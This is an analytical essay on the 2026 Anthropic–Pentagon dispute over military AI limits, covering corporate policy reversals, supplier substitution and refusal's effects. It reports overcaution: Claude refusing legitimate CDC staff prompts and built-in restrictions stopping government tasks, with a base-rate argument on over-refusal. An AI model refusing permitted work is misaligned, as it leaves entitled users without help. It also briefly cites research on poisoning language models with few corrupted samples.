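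The last safeguard is OpenAI's staff. The company says that cleared engineers will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". People can notice what a classifier misses, such as a project whose stated purpose keeps changing. But they can't read every request on a busy system, and OpenAI has not said whether they can stop a request. The government grants their clearances and can withdraw them. Staff who see misuse on a classified network cannot lawfully describe it to the public, but they can report it to their managers, who could threaten to end the contract.

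### Why a refusal can look like a defect

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency and outside partners to adapt the model's use to the CDC's mission. The District Court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix. The government still repeatedly cited the incident as evidence that Anthropic's models might fail the military.

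The court did not describe the refused prompts. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, writes that Anthropic had programmed Claude to refuse the word "pathogen". The court's order does not support this claim, but the refusals could plausibly have involved pathogens, because the same request can serve a vaccine or a weapon. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic described a request about a grant proposal for making a virus progressively more harmful. In remarks carried by WDBO, the company said such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the pathogen more dangerous.

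A safeguard designed for the public will wrongly block many more harmless requests for each dangerous one it stops when the users are public health scientists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter catches 99 percent of dangerous requests about pathogens and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. If one in a hundred such requests from the public is dangerous, about half of the requests the filter blocks are dangerous. If only one in 100,000 from CDC staff is dangerous, the same error rates mean the filter blocks about a thousand legitimate requests for every dangerous one.

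Refusals also have different consequences for vendors and commanders. A vendor with millions of anonymous customers may accept a few wrongful refusals to stop one attack, and a refused customer can usually go elsewhere. A commander has vetted the users and already has legal authority for the mission, so a refusal is an equipment failure, possibly with lives at stake. Michael made this complaint on CNBC, saying that Claude had "a different policy preference" built into it. Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says* reported his argument that this could leave troops with ineffective equipment.

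Restrictions the customer does not know about are worse, because a commander can't plan around them. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a diary of the July court hearing, records the government's argument that undisclosed guardrails reflecting a company's private morality could endanger troops. The fear is more that Claude will refuse something unforeseen than that it will refuse to help build a nerve agent, which nobody at the Pentagon had asked for.

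Testing partly addresses this problem. The District Court found that the Pentagon tests each Claude model on the scenarios it intends to use the model for, and that the government had offered no evidence that such tests would miss tampering. Testers should therefore find refusals on planned tasks before deployment. They are less likely to find refusals on tasks nobody anticipated, which are common in war. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to this uncertainty and noted that built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

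Anthropic's remedy was to fit the restrictions to the customer. That makes sense for the CDC, whose staff obviously need to ask about disease. It also means the most trusted customers get the fewest safeguards, and those customers would include a government that misuses AI against its own population.

### Whether a tool should carry its maker's values

The Internet Governance Project objects to engineering social values into a product. It argues that technology is "a crude instrument" for controlling moral behavior because a built-in rule can't take account of who is asking and why. On this view, laws and institutions should govern how people use a tool, and the tool should do what its user tells it.

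This objection is strong against the CDC refusals, because the requests came from the appropriate institution. It is weaker against Anthropic's red lines, which were contract terms, not rules built into the model. The government feared that Anthropic might one day build them in.

The usual reply is that the maker knows best where its product fails. The Internet Governance Project itself accepts this point and wants companies to have a larger role in governing AI, with transparency and accountability, because they know their systems in more detail than governments do. Amodei made the same argument in a January 15 email to the Pentagon, writing that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

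The argument from failure modes works well for autonomous weapons. It also applies to a small part of the surveillance question, because Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But the rest of the company's case is based on values. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is an honest reason but unrelated to failure modes.

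In *(Ir-)Responsible by Design*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues think that a company's guardrails can add precaution during design but cannot replace legal reviews of weapons. They are scholars of law, politics, ethics and engineering who advise on such reviews. International law requires states that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons before using them, but only some states do so, and their rigor varies. Dorsey and colleagues also doubt that the dispute should be about reliability, since that could allow autonomous targeting once the models improve.

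### How reliable the models are in military work

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons depends on the claim that today's frontier models make too many serious mistakes. According to the District Court, the government did not dispute the more general point that language models can produce answers that diverge from their developers' goals or reflect mistakes in their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Anthropic said its judgment on weapons came from its own training and testing of Claude, but the court's account includes no error rates.

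Dorsey and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and handle tasks outside their training data badly. Battlefields change constantly, and enemies try to make them unfamiliar, so no fixed dataset can cover them. They also cite Anthropic's research finding that a small number of corrupted training samples can "poison" a language model of any size. They conclude that for the foreseeable future language models should probably be nowhere near targeting decisions.

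Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the same weakness, which engineers call brittleness, in military AI more broadly. A targeting model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. A system trained on many climates but repeatedly adjusted after trials in Europe may get worse in the tropics, because the adjustments fit it too closely to European conditions. Such failures are hard to detect in peacetime because nobody can fully inspect how the model reaches its answers. Their position paper draws on earlier research, and many of its examples concern systems that recognize objects in images, which may fail differently from a language model like Claude.

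On the other side, the Internet Governance Project states that AI-enabled detection and strike systems in Ukraine have engaged targets at three to four times the usual rate, with fewer casualties. It gives no source or method for the figure. A higher engagement rate is also weak evidence that the targets were the right ones. These systems, too, are mostly not language models.

The theoretical case for caution is reasonable, but none of these works measures how often a frontier model picks the wrong target. It would be more useful to compare models with people, who also misidentify targets. The Pentagon's evaluations of Claude compare its answers with human responses, which is the right kind of test, but the court's findings include no scores. Anthropic said that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, but that feedback covers work such as intelligence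 analysis and planning. The usage policy had barred lethal autonomous warfare from the start, so the feedback is not evidence that Claude could do it safely.

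## Whether profit-seeking companies keep their limits

A contract clause or a filter restrains the military only for as long as the company keeps it. Companies can rewrite a usage policy whenever they like, and many critics expect them to do so as soon as a limit becomes expensive. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Limits on military use cost a company revenue, because a rich customer wants the uses it forbids.
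2. When a company drops a limit, the harm falls mostly on outsiders, such as the people an army watches or bombs.
3. A company that keeps a limit loses business to competitors that don't.
4. Investors can replace managers who keep a costly limit anyway.

If all four premises are true, companies will tend to drop their expensive limits, which makes them poor guardians of those limits. The premises about revenue, competitors and investors are questions of evidence, and the answers could differ between companies. The premise about outsiders depends mostly on who buys AI and who is harmed by it, though one can still check how much of the harm comes back to the company through boycotts, resignations or lawsuits. The conclusion describes a tendency, so one company keeping its limits doesn't refute it.

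### Four changes of policy

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on January 10, 2024, without announcing that it had dropped its ban on military use. The old text prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new text tells users not to harm themselves or others and gives "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentions the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. OpenAI first said that it wanted a clearer, more readable policy. It then added that it hoped to do some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the word "military" in the old policy had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

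Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone leaves OpenAI free to support the systems around them, including command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought OpenAI's new policy put legality ahead of safety. Two years later, OpenAI agreed to let its AI be used for "all lawful purposes".

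Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download free, bans military, warfare and espionage uses, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but allowed US defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama, which Deccan Herald describes as an exception to the policy. Meta extended the offer to agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, explained the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wanted American open models to become the world's standard ahead of Chinese ones, and he wrote that the countries that deploy AI are responsible for using it ethically. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weak points.

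Google's pledge was the most explicit of the four. In 2018 it listed applications that it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. In February 2025 it removed the list, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which it thinks democracies should win. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles applied a similar test to harmful technology in general but excluded these weapons outright. Fortune (2025) reported that when reporters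 asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred them to the same post, which does not mention those promises.

Anthropic's change concerned how it develops AI, not how customers use it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, introduced in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried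 on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for letting readers believe the pause was binding. But they also note that it lowered none of its existing protections, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody expects the company to keep. Outsiders reacted more harshly. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

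The stated reasons for the revision do not link it to the Pentagon, and Anthropic covers military use in its usage policy. The revision still shows how the company behaves when a promise becomes hard to keep.

Google and Meta justified their policy changes by pointing to rival countries, and Anthropic by pointing to rival developers. OpenAI cited work it wanted to do. None of the four mentioned revenue, though a company probably wouldn't, and OpenAI and Google both won Pentagon awards after changing their policies. So the evidence supports the premise about competitors fairly directly, but the premise about revenue only by inference.

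These cases also exaggerate the trend somewhat, because a company that keeps its limits makes no news. Not every change loosened the rules. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) forbid customers to automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the best evidence on the other side. The contract was capped at $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year is about 2 percent of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic took in during 2025, a Wall Street Journal figure quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The supply-chain-risk designation was the larger threat, since it could drive away defense contractors and anyone nervous about the government, and Anthropic later said it might lose billions.

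The losses from the dispute are hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. Anthropic still told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

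The Pentagon has not relented either. On November 20, a day after Anthropic listed at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he blamed terms of service that rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is more than the two red lines cover.

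By taking the risk of refusing in February, Amodei showed some willingness to accept losses to keep a limit. In hindsight the refusal seems to have done the company little harm, but he could not have known that at the time.

In the same week, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. A pause would have stopped the company's main business, whereas the two red lines left nearly all of it intact. Perhaps companies keep the limits they can afford. This fits Anthropic's (2026) own account of the RSP, in which the company says it was able to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that this may not remain true of the stricter safeguards it would need for more capable models.

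The RSP is also the best example of competitors copying a limit instead of exploiting it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. This is an exception to the premise that restraint only helps rivals. But those frameworks deal with dangers such as home-made bioweapons, and no large customer is offering to pay for help with those, while the Pentagon was offering to pay for "all lawful uses".

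### Pressure from staff and customers

Google made its 2018 pledge under pressure from its own employees. Thousands of them signed a petition in April against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze military drone footage, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google published the principles in June.

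OpenAI's March 2026 amendment likewise followed a user boycott and an open letter from employees. In both cases, people inside or close to the company made it bear some of the consequences of harm it might do to others. Engineers are expensive to replace and users can leave, so even a company that cares only about money has to listen to them.

However, employees and users can only react to what they know about. Google's employees knew about Maven because colleagues were building it. Hardly anyone at a company can see what analysts do with a model on a classified network, and users can see none of it. Pressure from employees and users also has to last. Google kept its pledge for less than seven years, and OpenAI's amendment is too recent to judge.

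### Whether the refusal was marketing

Sanders and Schneier have a simpler explanation, that Anthropic held firm because it was good for business. Their argument that an ethical brand is valuable depends on rival models being about equally good. As evidence, they note that users prefer one company's best model to a rival's only about six times in ten, which they call a virtual tie. They add that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it signed with Palantir in 2024 and the Pentagon in 2025. They suggest the Pentagon contracts could become a trap for OpenAI, whose products now look political.

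Amodei does say that safety sells. In an interview summarized in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he credited the company's commercial success to models that are easy to control and understand, because businesses want them. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks would hurt its brand, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But this commercial incentive is mainly to make models reliable. An insurance company that wants a predictable model for processing claims has no particular reason to care about Pentagon surveillance.

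There are other problems with the marketing explanation:

- Anthropic did know that its customer was the military, but the terms of the 2025 deal barred both uses and the Pentagon had accepted them. Anthropic was refusing a change to the deal.
- Amodei was defending the limits in private emails by the middle of January, six weeks before he refused in public. He may have foreseen that the emails would come out, but a company that only wants attention doesn't usually start there.
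- A cheaper way to protect the brand was available. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, said that it had preserved the same red lines, and kept the business. It then faced a boycott, which nobody could have counted on beforehand.
- Brand may matter less than Sanders and Schneier assume. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a rough patch in the quality of its models, which suggests that customers can tell them apart.

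None of this proves that Amodei was sincere, and his sincerity may not matter much. Where a reputation for restraint is profitable, the argument that profit-seeking companies will abandon their limits fails. However, companies gain this reputation only from limits that customers can see. Anthropic gained credit for refusing in public, but it would have gained nothing from checking how the Pentagon used Claude, which in any case it could not do.

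Sanders and Schneier argue that, whatever Amodei's motives, companies will keep trying to impress customers and the Pentagon will keep trying to win wars, so the public should not assume that either is acting on its behalf. They conclude that Americans need a law against any military use they find unacceptable.

### Whether ownership rules change the incentive

Shareholders at most companies can vote out managers who sacrifice revenue for a principle, but Anthropic's shareholders cannot. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock for this reason.

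Under the registration statement that Anthropic published on October 26, 2026, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A single Class F share, owned by a company made up of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The founders' share lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 consecutive days, and then only after another 450 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning to investors that the arrangement could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

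So no group of outside investors can remove Amodei for losing the Pentagon's business, and the premise about investors is false of Anthropic, at least for now. The other premises still apply. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competitors, although the trust has existed since 2023. The company also needs a great deal of money to pay its suppliers, who expect payment whether or not they have votes. Financial Express puts its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

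The founders have money at stake too. Each will keep about 240 million shares after the offering, according to a separate Financial Express article. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth roughly $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens the incentive considerably but would still leave each with billions.

Formal powers can also fail when someone uses them. OpenAI's directors had no duty to make profits for shareholders when they fired Altman in November 2023. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity forced his return within five days. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. Anthropic's trust has firmer legal powers than OpenAI's board seems to have had in practice, but NDTV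 Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It can only choose most of the directors, who could. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Even if the structure works as Anthropic intends, it protects the founders' judgment, not any particular limit. The public purpose does not mention weapons or surveillance, so the founders are free to drop the two red lines. Elon Musk holds concentrated power at SpaceX, and its AI company, xAI, reportedly accepted "any lawful use". Shareholders also sometimes push for more safety. According to The Straits Times, Meta resisted shareholder activists for years over issues including children's safety, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

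### Limits that a company chooses for itself

Even if Anthropic's founders are sincere and nobody can remove them, they still decide which limits matter. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, credit Anthropic with going further than its competitors but call its limits "quite minimal". The ban on mass surveillance covers Americans and presumably leaves the Pentagon free to watch everyone else. The ban on fully autonomous weapons may not cover a system that picks targets for a person to approve. Dorsey and colleagues also suspect that the limits have much to do with managing legal risk, since governments may eventually adopt stricter rules on autonomous weapons and punish companies that ignored the problem.

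In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Army officer Scott Rutter makes a similar complaint from the opposite side. Anthropic agreed to missile and cyber defense uses in December 2025, and the military used its models in the war on Iran, in which US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,700 targets in the first 72 hours. Rutter considers it incoherent to accept these uses but object to autonomous targeting, and calls the result "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He also accuses Amodei of writing private exceptions into contracts instead of asking for public rules.

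Some of this is unfair. By the time the war began, the Pentagon already had Claude and Anthropic could not switch it off, although there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to. Amodei has said that domestic surveillance is a matter for Congress. And a person can coherently support a war while doubting that a machine should choose whom to kill in it, as many officers would say.

The complaint about selection is harder to answer. Any list of limits leaves things out, and a law passed by Congress might well protect only Americans too. But voters can punish members of Congress for what a law omits, and they can't do that to Anthropic. Its customers can leave, its employees can resign and its investors can sell, but a person in another country whose messages Claude sorts through can do none of these things, nor can an American who has never used the product.

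## Whether one company's refusal stops the military use

Even if a company's founders are sincere, cannot be removed and have chosen sensible limits, their refusal protects nobody if the military gets the same service from another supplier. Rozenshtein writes that if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else, and that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier. Whether this happens in a given case depends on how many other suppliers there are, how good they are and how quickly the military can switch.

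### The chance that somebody agrees

If five companies could each supply a model for some military use, and each refuses with probability 0.7 whatever the others do, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The military therefore has about an 83 percent chance of finding a supplier. That chance falls to 50 percent if each company refuses about 87 percent of the time, and to about 41 percent if each refuses 90 percent of the time.

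The same formula gives the chance of finding a willing supplier for other numbers of companies:

| Capable suppliers | Each refuses with probability 0.7 | Each refuses with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 8 | 94% | 57% |

The probabilities are invented. The calculation also makes four assumptions, none of them quite true: that any one of the suppliers could meet the military's needs, that they decide independently, that the military asks each of them once, and that switching is instant and free.

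Openly downloadable models make refusal less effective. A developer can forbid military use in the license, as Meta did for Llama, but it can't easily stop an army that has a copy. For any task such a model does well enough, a military can almost certainly find a supplier, however many companies refuse. The Pentagon already runs dozens of these models, and one of its new classified suppliers is Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July to ask about the deals.

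A company's refusal has more effect when suppliers differ in quality, because fewer of them could serve as adequate replacements. In February 2026, Claude was the only model running on the military's classified systems, so classified work depended on one supplier. Eight companies had signed up by May 1, but they are not all equivalent replacements, since Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies rather than model developers.

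Companies also respond to each other's choices. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of finding a willing one would fall to 30 percent, the same as with a single company. They might choose alike if engineers across the industry objected together. But one company's refusal can also make agreement more attractive to the others, because it leaves a contract free and because the government's treatment of Anthropic showed them what might happen if they refused. For this request, a 0.7 chance of refusal is probably too high, because Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use.

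The military can also ask the same company again. If a company has a 90 percent chance of refusing each year, the chance that it agrees at least once in five years is 41 percent, the same as the chance that at least one of five such companies agrees when each is asked once. This somewhat exaggerates the risk, since a company that refused last year will probably refuse again, but Google's pledge lasted less than seven years.

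The military loses access to the technology only if the company that refused also withdraws its product, and the gap then lasts as long as it takes to switch suppliers. The time needed to switch doesn't affect the chance of finding a willing supplier.

### Google and Project Maven

In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew its 18-month contract for Project Maven, the drone-footage program its employees had protested. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google kept working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to avoid other military AI contracts.

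The Pentagon kept using the algorithms that Google's employees had objected to building for most of a year after Google left. Lawfare recounts that a different company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. Google had helped with the handover, at least by approving the new vendor in its internal ethics review, according to an email by Google executive Kent Walker that The Intercept (2019) reported on.

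Other companies took up the remaining work after Google left Project Maven. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon, and The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir was building AI to analyze drone video. Palantir had already been working with the Maven team since 2018. The Pentagon later paid it under a $91.2 million Maven contract that began in September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.

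Google's executives had thought Maven could bring in $250 million a year. The effect of Google's refusal on the Pentagon is harder to identify. The Pentagon had nine months' notice and kept the algorithms, so the work may have continued without a gap.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued to sell cybersecurity services to Israel.

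By then the recordings were apparently gone. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved them out of a data center in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The agency thus apparently replaced Microsoft within days, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. The calculation would predict roughly this, since several large companies sell much the same storage service.

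There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft may have made it more expensive or awkward, but the agency has not said whether it did. Microsoft's own losses seem to have been small. The company also had trouble finding out what its customer was doing. A review in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, and the September decision relied on Microsoft's business records because the company would not look at the customer's content. Reporters with sources inside the agency prompted the process that led to that decision.

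### Replacing Claude

Anthropic refused new terms in February 2026 but did not withdraw Claude. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal from every use, including the analysis and planning that Anthropic was willing to support. The disruption that followed therefore resulted from expelling the company, and the Pentagon could have avoided it by keeping the old terms.

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on August 27. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), a March 6 memo by the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, implied a deadline of September 2, and a nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. The March memo also allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according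 to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Some units moved sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, by then a Palantir-run platform for intelligence and targeting, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the matter who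 said that Claude was still part of Maven and that the department had used it in operations against Iran as recently as late September. It is hard to say who was right, because Michael had reason to describe the transition as a success and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Perhaps some parts of Maven had switched and others had not.

On October 5, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". There are two reasons to read the statement cautiously. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). And in November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, but according to Freedom Bunker he had been asked whether it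 was using Claude at all.

Installing a different model was the easy part. A source close to Palantir told the magazine in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was simple. The work lay in everything people had built around Claude:

- Air Force Times (2026), carrying a Reuters report, found that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because some of its workflows had been made with Anthropic's coding tool.
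- Staff were doing some tasks by hand in Excel that Claude had done before.
- Some units delayed on purpose, hoping that the two sides would settle.
- A contractor, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon finished faster than that, either because he was too pessimistic or because it shortened the process.

The switch may also have made the work less safe for a while. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to over-trust machines, told Scientific American that users who had learned to check for Claude's typical mistakes would keep checking for those while the new model made different ones.

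Nobody outside the government can say whether Anthropic's refusal prevented either of the two uses the company forbade. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model within autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon denied wanting to do mass domestic surveillance. Military use of AI in general didn't stop. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Anthropic's deadline, and the Pentagon used Claude in that war.

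### What a refusal can still achieve

A refusal can delay military use, and the delay is most useful when the company withdraws its product and nobody else has one ready. Google's algorithms stayed in use after it left, and Unit 8200 had apparently moved its recordings before Microsoft withdrew its services. Anthropic's case produced seven months of upheaval, but Claude kept working for most of that time. Even a real delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example if a legislature passes a law.

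A refusal can also start a public argument. The day before Anthropic's deadline, several groups wrote to the leaders of the House Oversight Committee asking them to summon Hegseth and demand documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies. According to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), they said Americans should not have to rely on a private company as "the last line of defense" for their rights. The lawsuits then put the negotiators' emails on the public record. Results in Congress have been more limited. In March, Warren asked Hegseth about the new contracts, and in July she complained that the Pentagon had still given no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She sent ten more questions, including whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms it had refused Anthropic.

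One company's refusal most clearly affects the terms that its rivals accept. OpenAI's March amendment on surveillance resembles one of the limits that Anthropic had lost business over. OpenAI went further in July, when it said its contracts permit "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is more categorical than the contract language OpenAI published in February, which depended on what law and policy required, although a company's description of a contract is weaker evidence than the contract. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It might not have taken these steps if Anthropic had signed without objecting.

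Customers also rewarded the refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart on February 28, while users were uninstalling ChatGPT. Other companies become more likely to refuse if they expect the same reward.

The Pentagon, however, concluded that it should never again depend on one supplier. Michael called such dependence "irresponsible" in May, and in September he described it as a mistake regardless of the dispute. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would also push Anthropic to give way. The Pentagon has been moving from the top row of the table toward the bottom one, so the next company to refuse will probably have less effect than Anthropic did.

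This evidence comes from a handful of cases, which are a poor sample because they became famous when employees, reporters or angry officials made them public. If a company quietly refused a project, the public would not learn whether the military dropped it or a second company quietly agreed to do it. The famous cases could therefore understate how often refusal works or overstate how much attention it gets. The armies and agencies involved also keep the most important facts secret, such as what they did with the replacement.

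### When nobody can replace the supplier

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones steered over Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast was already off, and Musk refused an emergency request to turn it on. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack, but later corrected this.

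This refusal stopped that attack. The drones lost contact and washed ashore, and Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to. But the delay was short, since Ukrainian drones struck the fleet at Sevastopol on October 29. The refusal did SpaceX little visible harm, and in June 2023 the Pentagon said it had a contract with the company for Starlink in Ukraine. Ukraine may have suffered more. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed Musk for the deaths of civilians later killed by missiles from those ships.

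Musk feared that the attack could provoke a nuclear response from Russia. He may have been right to worry, and many officials in Washington shared his concern. But they had access to intelligence and answered to an elected president, while Musk was a private citizen deciding at short notice whether an allied country's attack should go ahead. He has since said that US sanctions prevented service in Crimea, and that he would have turned it on if the president had ordered him to. By that account he was leaving the decision to the government, though he had first said he wanted to keep his company from being complicit.

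Reuters reported a second episode in July 2025. It said that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022, in areas including the Kherson region, and that troops lost communications and failed to surround a Russian position. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate. If the episode happened as described, it went further than a refusal to extend service, which would have left the army where it was. Soldiers can be killed when a service they are relying on is withdrawn.

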